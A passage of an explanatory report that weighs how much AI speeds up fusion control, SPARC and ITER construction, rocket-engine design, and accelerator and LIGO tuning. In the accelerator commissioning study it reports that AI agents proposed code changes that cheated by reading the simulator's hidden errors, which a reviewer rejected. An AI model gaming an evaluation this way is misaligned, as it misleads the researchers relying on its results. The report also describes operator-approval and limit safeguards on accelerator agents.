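| Follow a pressure target and form an insulating layer inside the plasma | Neutral beams, gyrotrons | 0.8 ms | One shown | A reinforcement-learning policy set the heating, within safety limits |
| Avoid tearing modes | Gyrotron mirrors | 0.6 ms | 11 | 9 correct predictions; suppression reported in 3 shots, but a second account lists tearing in 2 of them |
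| Predict bursts from the plasma's edge | None | 0.2 ms | Not given | Median warning of about 100 ms, passed to a separate controller |
| Suppress Alfvén eigenmodes, waves driven by fast particles | Neutral beams | 0.65 ms | Not given | Detected and controlled the waves as the plasma current was rising |
| Match target profiles of density and rotation | Neutral beams, gyrotrons, gas valves | 15 ms | Not given | Accurate control across 33 points, with no error figure |

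These experiments show that very different models can run on a working tokamak through the same software. They provide much less evidence about how reliable each model is, because only the tearing-mode experiment includes a count of successes.

The framework has also made new controllers quicker to install. Rothstein told gHale that building PACMAN and installing the first model took months, while the second model took a couple of days. Because the first figure includes building the framework, the two don't show how much faster installation itself became, but every later model benefits from that work.

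AI controllers can also respond to hardware failures. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) describes a controller called ECHO that coordinates several gyrotrons. If one fails during a shot, ECHO changes the aim and power of the others to keep the heating as close as possible to the plan.

### Two accounts of the tearing-mode shots

The tearing-mode predictor was trained on 6,050 past DIII-D shots, of which 1,476 contained a tearing mode. When the predicted risk passes 10%, the controller re-aims one gyrotron at the surface inside the plasma where the instability tends to form. At 20% it re-aims a second, and so on. Moving the heating and changing the plasma takes around 200 milliseconds. In tests on past shots, most of the model's correct warnings came more than 500 milliseconds before the instability.

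In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) report on a session of 11 shots (199597 to 199607). They count nine correct predictions (82%) and say that re-aiming the gyrotrons prevented tearing modes in the last three shots. The two incorrect predictions were for shots at lower plasma current, in which a different instability triggered the tearing mode.

Sonker, Capone and colleagues describe eight of the same shots as a test of a different method, DynaBO. Before each shot, DynaBO chose where the gyrotrons should heat the plasma, and their aim stayed fixed during the shot. It combined a neural network trained on past shots with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can learn from a few results. Learning from so few results mattered because the team had only a few minutes between shots, and one new result is too little to retrain a neural network.

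By their count, four of the eight shots avoided a tearing mode. They list tearing modes in shots 199605 and 199606, two of the three that Farre-Kaga and colleagues count as successful suppression. They list none in shot 199599, which Farre-Kaga and colleagues don't count as a success. The two papers, which share several authors, also disagree on whether the gyrotron mirrors moved during the shots. Different definitions of a tearing mode might explain some of the conflict over outcomes, but not the disagreement about the mirrors.

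The comparison with earlier experiments is also weak. Of 61 similar past shots, 47 had tearing modes, so 23% avoided them, compared with four of eight (50%) with DynaBO. If the true rate were still 23%, four or more successes in eight shots would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Sonker, Capone and colleagues say that eight shots are too few for statistical significance. One of their four successes, shot 199601, may also have been stable because of extra microwave power, which is the explanation Farre-Kaga and colleagues give.

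### Diag2Diag and the missing measurements

AI can also get more information out of a shot. A Thomson scattering system, one of the most important instruments on a tokamak, fires a laser through the plasma and measures the temperature and density of the electrons from the scattered light. It gives fine spatial detail, but its pulses can be several milliseconds apart, so it can miss an edge-localised mode, a burst of heat and particles from the plasma's edge. Researchers want to understand these bursts because they could erode the walls of a power plant. Operators can fire the laser up to 10,000 times a second, but only briefly, because it overheats.

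Diag2Diag is a neural network that estimates what the laser would have measured between its pulses. Jalalvand, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Super-Resolution*, paired each laser measurement with the latest readings from five other types of sensor, some of which take more than a million readings a second. The network learned to predict the laser measurement from the other readings, so it can also make predictions for moments when the laser did not fire. The final version, *Multimodal super-resolution* (2025), appeared in Nature Communications.

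Once trained, Diag2Diag doesn't need the laser's readings, so it could also replace them if the laser fails. The Department of Energy's *Filling in the Gaps* describes this as a way to keep fusion devices running safely when sensors break.

The team checked Diag2Diag's output against a shot with more than 20 nearly identical edge bursts. The laser had measured each burst at different stages, so the researchers could combine the measurements into a composite of one complete burst. Diag2Diag's reconstruction of a single burst closely matched this composite. The match is good evidence because the composite is built from real laser measurements. But this check only works when bursts repeat almost exactly, and the method would be most useful for bursts that vary.

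In an earlier test of the idea, a related network reconstructed a density sensor's signal from temperature readings. The team fed the real and reconstructed signals to an existing detector of Alfvén eigenmodes, and its scores for the two closely matched.

The researchers then used Diag2Diag to study how extra magnetic coils suppress edge bursts. According to the leading theory, the coils create small magnetic islands that flatten the temperature and density at the top and bottom of the plasma's steep edge. The reconstructed data showed flattening in both places, as simulations had predicted, although the density at the bottom evolved differently. The team presents this as new evidence for the theory. The agreement can't also be an independent check of Diag2Diag, because that would assume the theory is right.

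### Whether AI control saves shots

AI control could speed up fusion research by holding a plasma in conditions that ordinary control can't maintain, or by helping researchers learn more from each shot. The tearing-mode session attempted the first. Its plasmas were in a range that retains heat well and might suit a continuously running power plant, but is very prone to tearing. If a controller could reliably keep plasmas stable in this range, researchers could run experiments there that are now impractical. This benefit couldn't be measured as a speed-up, because there is no slower method to compare with.

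Diag2Diag can reconstruct a single burst, whereas researchers previously had to combine more than 20. The main gain is that researchers can study irregular bursts, which they can't combine. Experiments don't become 20 times faster, because all those bursts came from a single shot.

None of these experiments measured whether a team needed fewer shots to reach a goal with AI than without it, or whether the result came sooner. The closest evidence is a test in which Sonker, Capone and colleagues replayed records of 281 past shots. DynaBO found good heating settings quickly, while a standard version without the neural network needed more than 500 steps to settle on them. The team did not run the standard version for comparison in the live session.

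Subbotin and colleagues' controllers worked the first time, which probably saved some tuning shots, but the team did not count how many. Faster decisions also do not let a tokamak fire more often. Plasmas on DIII-D usually last only a few seconds, so most of a two-hour session with 11 shots is spent between shots.

AI could save more time before an experiment begins. To plan a shot, physicists propose how the plasma's current, density and shape should change, retune a simulated controller, run the simulation and try again if it fails. Adishchev and colleagues trained a single policy to follow many plans for EAST, a Chinese tokamak, without retuning for each one. They tested it on 1,024 simulated plans in which the plasma starts against the inner wall and must pull away from it. The plasma pulled away in 86% of cases, but only 58% held the new configuration until the end of the 1.2-second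 simulation. At the highest currents, 28% did, perhaps because some of those plans are physically impossible. The researchers do not report how much planning time the policy saves, and they have not tried it on the real machine.

### New machines and disruptions

Machine time is the tightest limit on testing. Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) call access to DIII-D "competitive and rare" in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*. They trained policies on a model built from about 16,000 past shots, then tested them in two shots. At four to five seconds each, the 16,000 shots contain only about 20 hours of plasma, recorded over more than a decade. During that time, engineers replaced sensors, heating equipment and parts of the wall, so some of the records don't reflect the current machine.

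Past records also differ from live readings, because researchers clean up the records after a shot, whereas a controller has to use noisier measurements as they arrive. The team trained a second network to convert clean data into realistic live readings, which greatly improved the policies in simulation. On the real machine, the typical error was about 20% of the target for rotation but 52% for electron temperature, which stayed too high for most of the test. The training did not include failures of sensors or heating equipment, which are common in real experiments.

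A new tokamak has no past shots, so its first controllers must be developed using simulations or data from other machines. Choi and colleagues trained a policy on up to 4,000 simulated ITER-scale shots of 200 seconds each, or about nine days of plasma. They then changed the simulator's physics, including how heat moves through the plasma, and report that the policy still controlled it well without retraining. The simulation did not separately model the delays of real coils and heating systems. The policy also has no independent way to detect a biased sensor. If the energy reading is 10% too high, bringing it to the target leaves the true energy about 9% below target.

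Princeton Engineering reports that a machine-learning method for suppressing edge bursts worked on two tokamaks, DIII-D and South Korea's KSTAR. PACMAN's developers expect it to be easy to adapt to other tokamaks, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), but all five of its reported experiments were on DIII-D. Google DeepMind is investigating control policies for SPARC that would sweep the exhaust heat along the wall so that no single area takes too much.

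Disruptions can do more damage in larger tokamaks such as ITER, so researchers have tried to learn the warning signs on smaller machines. Lab Manager's *AI Speeds Efforts to Develop Clean, Virtually Limitless Fusion Energy* reported that one neural network trained on DIII-D reliably predicted disruptions on the larger JET. ITER is much larger than JET, and its operators will want as few disruptions as possible, but measuring a predictor's accuracy there will require some.

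## Designing and building the hardware: SPARC, ITER and printed rocket engines

A controller can save shots only after the tokamak is built, and building a new one takes years. There is a fairly clear record of how that time is spent on SPARC, the compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is assembling in Devens, Massachusetts.

### SPARC's calendar, 2018 to 2027

Commonwealth Fusion Systems spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018. Its plan depended on a new kind of magnet wound from high-temperature superconductor, which carries large currents without resistance in magnetic fields too strong for older superconductors. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. SPARC's top field of 12.2 tesla is 2.3 times ITER's 5.3, so each cubic metre can produce about 28 times as much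 power and the machine can be much smaller. According to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), SPARC will be the size of existing mid-sized tokamaks and should produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power with a Q above 10.

The magnets were also the main risk. They were the top concern of the plasma physicists who reviewed the early plans, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article written for the company. The company therefore built two large prototypes first. One, which worked in 2021, was a test version of the toroidal-field magnets, the coils that surround the ring and hold a steady field. The other, which worked in 2024, tested the technology for the central solenoid, a coil in the hole of the ring whose changing field drives current through the plasma.

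| Date | Milestone | Main work since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Company founded | |
| 2021 | First toroidal-field prototype works | Magnet research and design, then fabrication and testing |
| 2024 | Central-solenoid prototype works | Detailed design, fabrication and testing |
| April 2025 | Assembly of SPARC under way | Fabrication of parts |
| October 2025 | First half of the vacuum vessel arrives (48 tons) | Fabrication and delivery |
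| January 2026 | First of 18 toroidal-field magnets in place | Fabrication, testing and assembly |
| August 2026 | 13 toroidal-field magnets tested | Fabrication, testing and assembly |
| 2027 | Expected start of operation | Remaining assembly and commissioning |

The assembly date comes from Nuclear Engineering International, and the vessel's arrival from Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

The expected start is nine years after the company's founding. Design could have determined the schedule only during the three years before the first prototype. If those years had been spent entirely on design and AI had made that work instantaneous, the project would still have taken six years, a project speed-up of 1.5. The true limit is probably lower, because those three years also included making and testing a large magnet. Engineers kept designing after 2021, but much of that work overlapped with fabrication.

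Funding also had to wait for testing. Shankland credits the 2021 prototype with bringing in a $1.8 billion funding round, out of the $4 billion the company has raised. Even a very good simulation of the magnet would probably not have persuaded investors to pay for the machine.

SPARC's schedule has slipped by at least a year. When the first prototype worked in 2021, the company and MIT expected to complete SPARC in 2025. According to Latitude Media, the aim by January 2026 was to start running it by 2027. Redl (2026), who works for the company, gave 2027 as the expected date in a conference abstract that May. Shankland wrote in late August that operation would begin "in coming months".

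Magnet installation has slipped too. Axios' *From years to weeks* reported in January 2026 that the company had installed the first of the 18 toroidal-field magnets, which weigh 24 tons each, and planned to install the rest by midyear. By late August it had tested 13. If it tests every magnet before installing it, at least five were still not installed two months after the planned finish. The 13 tested magnets were nearly identical. One of the company's engineers had worried that factory-made magnets would vary, which would have limited SPARC's performance and made the computer models less reliable.

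Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, called SPARC "about 80% complete" in August (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). That figure doesn't show when SPARC will be finished, because the remaining work includes pumping the vessel down to a vacuum, cooling the magnets and running all the systems together for the first time, and a fault at any of these steps could take weeks to fix.

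The next step is first plasma, a low-power trial of the whole machine. Operators will then raise the power from shot to shot until Q exceeds 1. In January the company was still aiming to reach that point in 2027. If SPARC also starts up in 2027, it will have less than a year to meet that target, and better shot planning could make a visible difference.

### The digital twin

Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced its digital twin of SPARC in January 2026, together with NVIDIA and the German engineering company Siemens. The company's *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion* explains what each partner supplies.

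Siemens supplies the engineering software for SPARC, which has more than two million parts. Its Teamcenter program stores the design and manufacturing data, and engineers draw the parts in another program, Designcenter NX. They also use NX to check that everything will still fit when SPARC is running, because the magnets shrink as they cool, the vacuum vessel expands as it heats up, and electromagnetic forces shift some of the magnets and whatever is attached to them. Engineers simulate these movements, import the results and look for components that come too close together. If they find a clash at this stage, they can fix it by revising a drawing, whereas a clash found during assembly could require a new part that takes months to arrive.

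This check probably helps construction more than anything else in the twin, but nothing in the company's description of it involves AI. The company says the Siemens tools speed up its design and manufacturing but gives no figure.

NVIDIA supplies software to build a three-dimensional model of the machine from the Siemens designs and connect it to physics simulations, some conventional and others surrogates. The company wants physicists in the control room to see measurements from a shot next to the predictions for it, and to try out settings for the next one. Fortune (2026) reports that the digital twin should also let staff answer questions about SPARC without opening it up. That will matter more once fusion neutrons have made the inside of the machine radioactive.

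The company announced the twin about nine months after assembly began, so the twin's AI models came too late to shorten most of the design work and are mainly for operation. *Digital Twin framework development for SPARC and ARC*, a 2024 conference abstract, describes a twin that staff could update while SPARC runs and use to track each component's remaining life. The abstract also discusses ARC, the company's planned power plant, which will have far fewer sensors than SPARC. Operators there would have to rely on a model to work out the state of the machine, and the model could learn from several plants at once.

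One part of the twin, the Boundary Digital Twin, combines physics and engineering models to predict where the heat leaving SPARC's plasma will go. Redl expects this heat to flow in a layer only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres wide, carrying about 10 gigawatts per square metre along the magnetic field lines, roughly 160 times the heat flux at the surface of the Sun. The wall meets the field lines at a shallow angle, which spreads the heat out, but a small error in aiming the heat could still damage the surface. Operators would check the predictions after each shot and adjust the next one.

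In October 2026 the US government backed a larger SPARC twin, led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems. It is one of 12 projects that share $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The twin is meant to forecast a complete shot in under 20 minutes, soon enough to help set up the next one (Antipov, 2026, *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками*). The platform will combine three established plasma codes, M3D-C1, TRANSP and XGC, with surrogates, and will draw on data from earlier fusion experiments. Once SPARC is running, the team will compare each forecast with the measurements and correct the model before the next shot.

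Whether 20 minutes is fast enough depends on how often SPARC fires. The DIII-D session on tearing modes had 11 shots in two hours, about one every 11 minutes, and at that pace the forecast would arrive after the next shot. A larger machine with more powerful magnets may need longer between shots. Physicists will also want to compare several settings, so they will need either forecasts that take much less time than the gap between shots or enough computers to run many forecasts at once.

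The partners plan to test their methods on a working fusion machine before they connect them to SPARC. Antipov doesn't name the machine, but DIII-D is an obvious candidate. General Atomics, which operates DIII-D, is one of the partners. Latitude Media reports that the company unveiled its own digital twin in October 2025 using the same NVIDIA platform. A test on DIII-D could measure how accurate the forecasts are, although the machine can't reproduce SPARC's magnetic field or fusion power.

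### "Years" into "weeks"

When the company announced the twin, Mumgaard said it would "compress years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization". He also predicted that the technology will change how the company builds and operates fusion machines (Nuclear News, *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin*, 2026). If "years" means two years and "weeks" means four weeks, the speed-up would be 26-fold.

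SPARC has not run, so nobody has yet compared the two ways of finding good settings. The claim also implies that a search in simulation can replace experiments. But even if the twin proposes a good setting in a week, SPARC will still have to reach first plasma and complete a series of increasingly powerful shots before anyone can try the setting at full power.

Mumgaard, the chief executive, was more cautious when Axios asked how much sooner the company would reach its goals, and declined to give a number. He called AI a "general accelerant" and said its effect would look meaningful in hindsight. No such effect is visible yet in the company's targets. In January it expected ARC to supply electricity in the early 2030s, and World Nuclear News reported the same date in August.

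There is better evidence that the calculations are getting faster. The company describes two stages: rewriting conventional simulations to run on NVIDIA's processors, then training surrogate models on those simulations. For the first stage, EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work* reports that NVIDIA's cuPlasma software cut one large three-dimensional simulation from four months to just over four days. NVIDIA compared 60 of its newest graphics processors with 60 systems built on ordinary processors, so the 30-fold gain comes from different chips and the software written for them.

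cuPlasma solves the physics equations directly, without a trained model, and NVIDIA is developing it with other fusion companies and national laboratories, not specifically for SPARC. Still, faster simulations make surrogates cheaper to train. They don't make them cheap: 100 simulations of that size would keep the same 60 processors busy for more than a year.

SPARC's first year of operation will provide a much better test of Mumgaard's claim. The company could publish its forecast for each shot beforehand and then report how far off it was. It could also count the shots between first plasma and Q above 1. That count would be hard to interpret, because there will be no second SPARC operating without a digital twin for comparison. Experienced operators and a conservative design could also keep the number low. Phil Snyder, who leads the company's plasma physics, told Shankland that a machine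 designed for Q above 10 has a comfortable margin for reaching 1.

### AI in ITER's construction

ITER is much further from its first experiments. Workers began assembling the tokamak in 2020. The project had planned a first plasma in 2025, but the schedule it presented in 2024 has research operation starting in 2034. Much of the delay comes from physical defects and their repair. Sections of the vacuum vessel arrived with edges too misshapen to weld as planned, and corrosion had begun to crack cooling pipes on the thermal shields.

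Simon McIntosh of ITER says that AI help with construction "is something we can use today". An AI assistant called Lucy searches the project's document systems and finds engineering records and technical notes in seconds, a task staff used to do by hand. This makes one step much faster, but it brings the finish date forward only when a missing document is holding up work that everything else is waiting for.

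Progress tracking could have a more direct effect. Antonio Policicchio of NTT Data Italy, a technology services company, described projects that scan construction sites with LiDAR, which measures distances using laser pulses. Comparing the scans with the design can show which components are in place and which are late or out of position. A manager who learns of a misplaced support before workers build around it may avoid weeks of rework. Policicchio also described software that monitors pumps and cooling systems for early signs of failure, so that staff can replace a part before it stops the plant.

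ITER reports no measured time savings from any of these tools. McIntosh says that AI can "possibly" accelerate construction, and Policicchio, whose company sells this kind of work, expects it to become a key means of reducing delays. ITER could test this by recording how long managers had to act after each tool's warnings and what the delay would have cost. But a project this large is built only once, so any estimate of the time saved would depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the tools.

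### Wall materials and neutrons

A finished tokamak can show that fusion works without showing that a power plant would last. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron carries away about 80% of the energy, or 14.1 million electronvolts. Magnetic fields don't confine neutrons, so the neutrons fly into the surrounding structure and knock atoms in the metal out of place. Some also change the atoms they hit into other elements and release helium, which collects in tiny bubbles. Over time the metal can swell, harden and become brittle.

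Engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom, the average number of times that each atom has been knocked out of place. A wall receiving one megawatt of neutron power per square metre accumulates about 10 displacements per atom in its steel during a year of continuous operation. The time a test takes is the target dose divided by the dose rate:

t = D / r

Testing a steel meant to survive 50 displacements per atom takes five years at 10 displacements per atom per year. A neutron source twice as intense would cut this to two and a half years of beam time, and maintenance interruptions would add to that. Technicians then have to cut up and test the radioactive samples behind heavy shielding. This is fixed time in the strict sense. Raising the intensity further can distort the result, because damaged metal partly repairs itself as its atoms move around. Compressing ten years of damage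 into one leaves less time for these repairs and can produce a different material.

Faster irradiation methods have limits. Ion beams can deliver high doses within days, but they penetrate only a few thousandths of a millimetre, too shallow for ordinary strength tests. Fission reactors can irradiate larger pieces, but their neutrons carry much less energy than those in a fusion plant. In steel, they usually produce less than one helium atom per million atoms for each displacement per atom, compared with about ten in a fusion plant. A steel that does well in a fission reactor may therefore fail in a fusion plant because of the extra helium.

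Europe plans to address the shortage of suitable neutron sources with IFMIF-DONES, an accelerator facility near Granada in Spain that will produce neutrons by firing deuterium nuclei into a stream of liquid lithium. It won't begin irradiating samples until the 2030s. The ARC plant is due to start up in the early 2030s, before DONES could finish a multi-year test. SPARC can't provide this test because its shots will last only about ten seconds at full power, and it would need around three million of them to add up to one year.

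Engineers can partly design around the missing data. The ARC concept that MIT researchers published in 2015 had a vacuum vessel that operators could replace regularly, so no vessel would have to last the life of the plant. This lowers the dose a material must withstand, but it means more shutdowns and more radioactive waste. It also makes the first plant part of the testing programme.

AI is helping with a related problem, the damage that the plasma itself does to the wall. MPEX, the materials test device that Oak Ridge National Laboratory is building in Tennessee, will study this damage but won't produce fusion neutrons. *MPEX AI Digital Twins Milestone Report* (Staebler, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes progress on two tools for the device: a controller for hot spots in its helicon, which makes plasma with radio waves, and a digital twin for assessing damage from an electron beam.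 Oak Ridge's *AI accelerated fusion materials test facility* lists shortening the time from the end of construction to the first discoveries as one of the aims. That is plausible, since new machines often take a long time to reach their intended power. The same models could also rule out weak materials before they take up space in a neutron source, so engineers might need fewer of the multi-year tests.

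### Rocket engines designed by software

Small rocket engines are much faster to build and test than SPARC or ITER, because a team can print one in metal and fire it within weeks. LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs engines with a program called Noyron. An engineer enters requirements such as the thrust and the propellants, and Noyron calculates the dimensions and produces a complete, printable shape, including the cooling channels inside the walls.

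Noyron is mostly a system of rules encoded by its developers, including formulas for combustion, heat and strength, the practical knowledge of an engine designer, and the limits of the printing process. The same requirements always give the same design. The company markets it as AI, although it does not learn from examples as a language model or other neural network does. When the result of an engine firing doesn't match a calculation, the developers can correct the relevant rule, and the correction carries over to every later engine.

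LEAP 71 announced its first engine test in June 2024. The engine, printed from a copper alloy, burned kerosene and liquid oxygen and produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about half a ton. The company tested it at Airborne Engineering, a test company in Westcott, England. According to LEAP 71, it worked on the first attempt and completed a 12-second burn. In December 2024 LEAP 71 announced a successful firing of another 5-kilonewton engine, an aerospike. An aerospike has a central spike that the exhaust flows along, instead of a bell-shaped nozzle. It can work efficiently over a wide range of altitudes, but the spike is hard to cool because it sits in the hot gas.

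LEAP 71 says the first engine took less than two weeks to go from final specification to manufacturing. That figure excludes the wait for the test stand and the years the developers spent writing the design rules. Published speed-ups for surrogate models similarly exclude the training runs. Nobody timed a conventional team on the same specification.

Another weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from LEAP 71 itself. Calculating a failure rate would require a list of every engine the company printed and tested, not just announcements of successful firings. A 12-second burn is long enough to show that the cooling works at a steady temperature, but a rocket's first stage typically fires for two minutes or more. The test stand supplied the propellants under pressure, so the engine didn't need turbopumps, the fast-spinning machines that feed large engines and are among their most difficult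 parts. Each Merlin engine on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket has about 170 times the thrust of the engine tested.

Even so, design speed can matter far more here than for SPARC. In the table, the durations for both projects are invented, and only the design step is made ten times faster.

| | Small printed engine | New tokamak |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 weeks, cut to 1.2 | 24 months, cut to 2.4 |
| Fabrication and assembly | 3 weeks | 72 months |
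| Testing | 1 week | 12 months |
| Total before | 16 weeks | 108 months |
| Total after | 5.2 weeks | 86.4 months |
| Project speed-up | 3.1 | 1.25 |

The tokamak team saves more time, nearly two years compared with less than three months for the engine team. But the engine team can now complete ten cycles a year instead of three, while a tokamak team takes seven years to complete one. Each engine firing also reveals something that the calculations missed.

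Cheap tests also let designers take more risks. If an engine melts, the team loses a piece of copper and a few weeks, but it gains measurements that may improve the next design, so it can try a shape with only an even chance of working. A company with billions of dollars in a single machine can't take that risk. It has to check the design, build prototypes of the doubtful parts and leave generous margins, as Commonwealth Fusion Systems did with its magnets. Those precautions take up much of the time that faster design might have saved.

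## Tuning scientific instruments: particle accelerators and gravitational-wave detectors

Large scientific instruments often run for decades, and staff spend much of their time setting them up for each experiment, keeping them steady and tracing faults. AI can help more here than with fabrication, because much of the work is reading data, writing scripts and adjusting settings. Two well-documented examples are the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley, California, and LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves.

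### One request at the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source keeps electrons circulating in a ring, where they give off ultraviolet light and X-rays. The light feeds more than 40 beamlines, the stations where visiting scientists study materials, chemicals and biological samples. Operators run the machine through more than 230,000 channels, each holding one reading or setting. If they lose the beam, every beamline stops for at least half an hour and sometimes several hours.

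Accelerator operators have ready-made software for routine jobs, but an unusual test needs its own script. Whoever writes it has to find the right channels, look up past settings and debug the code. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes the Accelerator Assistant, a system that does this work. It connects a language model to the accelerator's channel database, archive of past readings and controls.

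The example concerns undulators, rows of magnets that make electrons wiggle and emit bright light. Changing the gap between the magnets tunes the light but can also disturb the electron beam. The user wanted to know whether the beam's height depended on whether the gap was opening or closing, an effect known as hysteresis. The user typed a request for the assistant to find the range of gaps each device had used in the past three days, then move each device through that range and back, with 30 points each way. At each point, the assistant was to wait five seconds and measure the beam five times. It was then to plot the results.

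The work went through these stages:

1. The assistant wrote a complete plan, in which each step listed the earlier results it needed.
2. It converted "last three days" into exact dates and times, and searched about 10,000 key channels for the ones that matched "ID gap" (ID stands for insertion device, the general term for such magnets) and "beam size".
3. It fetched the gap readings from the archive and calculated the minimum and maximum for each device.
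4. It wrote the script for the scan, starting with an outline and a description of the expected results. Another program checked the code before it ran, and an operator could review it too.
5. With an operator's approval, the script moved the magnets and recorded the beam size.
6. A final script plotted the measurements.

The Advanced Light Source requires an operator to approve any access that could change the machine's settings. According to *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025), the underlying software also lets operators edit or reject individual steps of a plan.

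Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours. Hellert and colleagues call this a speed-up of two orders of magnitude, and Berkeley Lab's *AI for smarter, more powerful, more efficient particle accelerators* (2026) puts it at 100 times. Both figures rest on an estimate of how long an expert would typically need, not on a timed trial. If "several hours" means four hours and "a few minutes" means three minutes, this step is 80 times faster.

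The measurement itself still took about an hour. Each device had 60 points, each requiring five seconds for the magnets to settle and one second to measure, so it needed at least six minutes even if the magnets moved instantly. If preparation originally took four hours, the whole job would shrink from five hours to just over one, a speed-up of 4.8 times. But if the next free slot on the machine were a week away, faster preparation would not make the test happen any sooner.

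The scan showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists had expected. This is a useful check on the accelerator but not a scientific discovery, and one successful task is little evidence of how often the assistant would fail. Research at the beamlines could benefit indirectly if operators traced faults faster and restored the beam sooner, but Hellert and colleagues give no figure for beam time gained.

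### What the agents may change

Several other accelerators now use the same software, including the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents there mostly read data. The software allows a command only if the channel is on an approved list and the new value is within that channel's limits. To measure beam quality in the injector, an agent runs a routine that physicists have already tested instead of writing its own.

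The facility has good reason to be careful, since every beamline depends on the same ring. The software also cannot yet resolve conflicts between two agents trying to adjust the same part of the machine.

AI agents are already useful for reading accelerator data. One agent went through two years of records to find which beam-position monitors had failed most often. Another looked for the source of an unwanted 60-hertz motion of the beam and found one magnet power supply that was much noisier than its neighbours. But engineers will repair the worst monitors in the next maintenance period, and the power supply has not yet been inspected. Faster diagnosis leads to faster repairs only if a technician, a spare part and a pause in operation are also available sooner.

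*Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues, 2026) surveyed accelerators in September 2025 and found that most had much less automation than this. The survey received 29 responses and graded the machines from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (no operator needed for routine running). About a third were at level 1, where software assists operators but automates little. Only the Large Hadron Collider at CERN reached level 4. 62% of respondents expected conventional programs that search for better settings to drive the next step, and very few named language models. The survey is more than a year old and language models have improved a great deal since, but even at level 5 people would still have to do physical repairs.

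### Rehearsing the start-up of a new ring

An accelerator is hardest to set up when it is new. Its magnets are slightly out of place and some of its sensors may be faulty, so the first electrons usually hit the wall of the beam pipe. Operators correct the magnets and inject more electrons until a beam keeps circulating. Physicists work out this procedure in simulation beforehand, and often have to rewrite it when the design changes.

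*Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms* (Hellert, 2026) used AI agents to improve the procedure for commissioning an accelerator. The test case was the accumulator ring, part of an upgrade to the Advanced Light Source. One agent proposed a change to the procedure's code, and an automated reviewer rejected changes that cheated, for example by reading the simulator's hidden errors. A fixed program then tried the new version on 50 simulated rings, each with different faults, and kept it only if the average number of injections fell.

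The best run cut the average number of injections from 207.5 to 20.3. However, the human procedure was easy to beat on this measure because its designers wanted a robust start to the whole commissioning process, not the fewest injections. Most of the gain came from dropping cautious or redundant steps, although the agents also found a new way to rescue a beam that kept getting lost. The result was measured on the same 50 rings that guided the search, so it may somewhat overstate the improvement.

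Some of that caution may be worth keeping. In a harder version, some simulated sensors were dead and some connections were reversed. The human procedure needed 713 injections and the fastest one from the agents needed 679, a saving of only 5%. This search also rewarded procedures for correcting faults, so it may have missed faster ones. A much slower procedure from the search took 1,371 injections but fixed about two-thirds of the reversed connections and identified most of the dead sensors.

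At one injection per second, the drop from 207.5 injections to 20.3 saves only about three minutes. The larger saving would be in the experts' work. Detailed start-up studies usually begin only when a design is nearly settled, because each change can mean redoing the procedure by hand. If agents wrote the procedures, physicists could check much earlier whether a proposed ring would be hard to start, and avoid building one that is. So far, this work has been done only in simulation.

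### The hiss in LIGO's mirrors

LIGO detects gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from colliding black holes and neutron stars. Each of its two observatories, in Washington State and Louisiana, has two arms 4 kilometres long. Laser light bounces between heavy mirrors that hang in the arms, and a passing wave slightly changes the arms' lengths. Even the strongest waves have the same effect as moving a mirror by only about 10⁻¹⁹ metres.

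Ocean waves and other ground vibrations slowly tilt LIGO's mirrors, so a feedback controller measures the tilt and pushes the mirrors back. This works well below a few hertz, but between 10 and 30 hertz the sensors' own noise is far larger than the real tilt, and the controller shakes the mirrors by reacting to that noise. In a LIGO news release (2025), Christopher Wipf, a LIGO scientist at Caltech, compares this to the faint hiss of noise-cancelling headphones in a quiet room.

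The tilt affects the measurement because the laser beam doesn't hit the mirror exactly at its axis of rotation. The apparent change in the arm's length is

ΔL = y × θ

where y is the beam's distance from the axis and θ is the tilt in radians. With the beam 1 millimetre off centre, a tilt of 10⁻¹⁶ radians produces a false signal of 10⁻¹⁹ metres, as large as a loud gravitational wave. The noise is worst at the low frequencies where the heaviest black holes merge, and where lighter pairs first become detectable before they collide.

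A filter can pass slow corrections and block fast ones, but a sharper filter also delays the corrections, and late pushes can make the mirrors swing more. LIGO has little room for delay because the pressure of its powerful laser light already makes one kind of tilt unstable. Engineers had spent more than a decade refining the controller by hand and still hadn't fully met their noise target.

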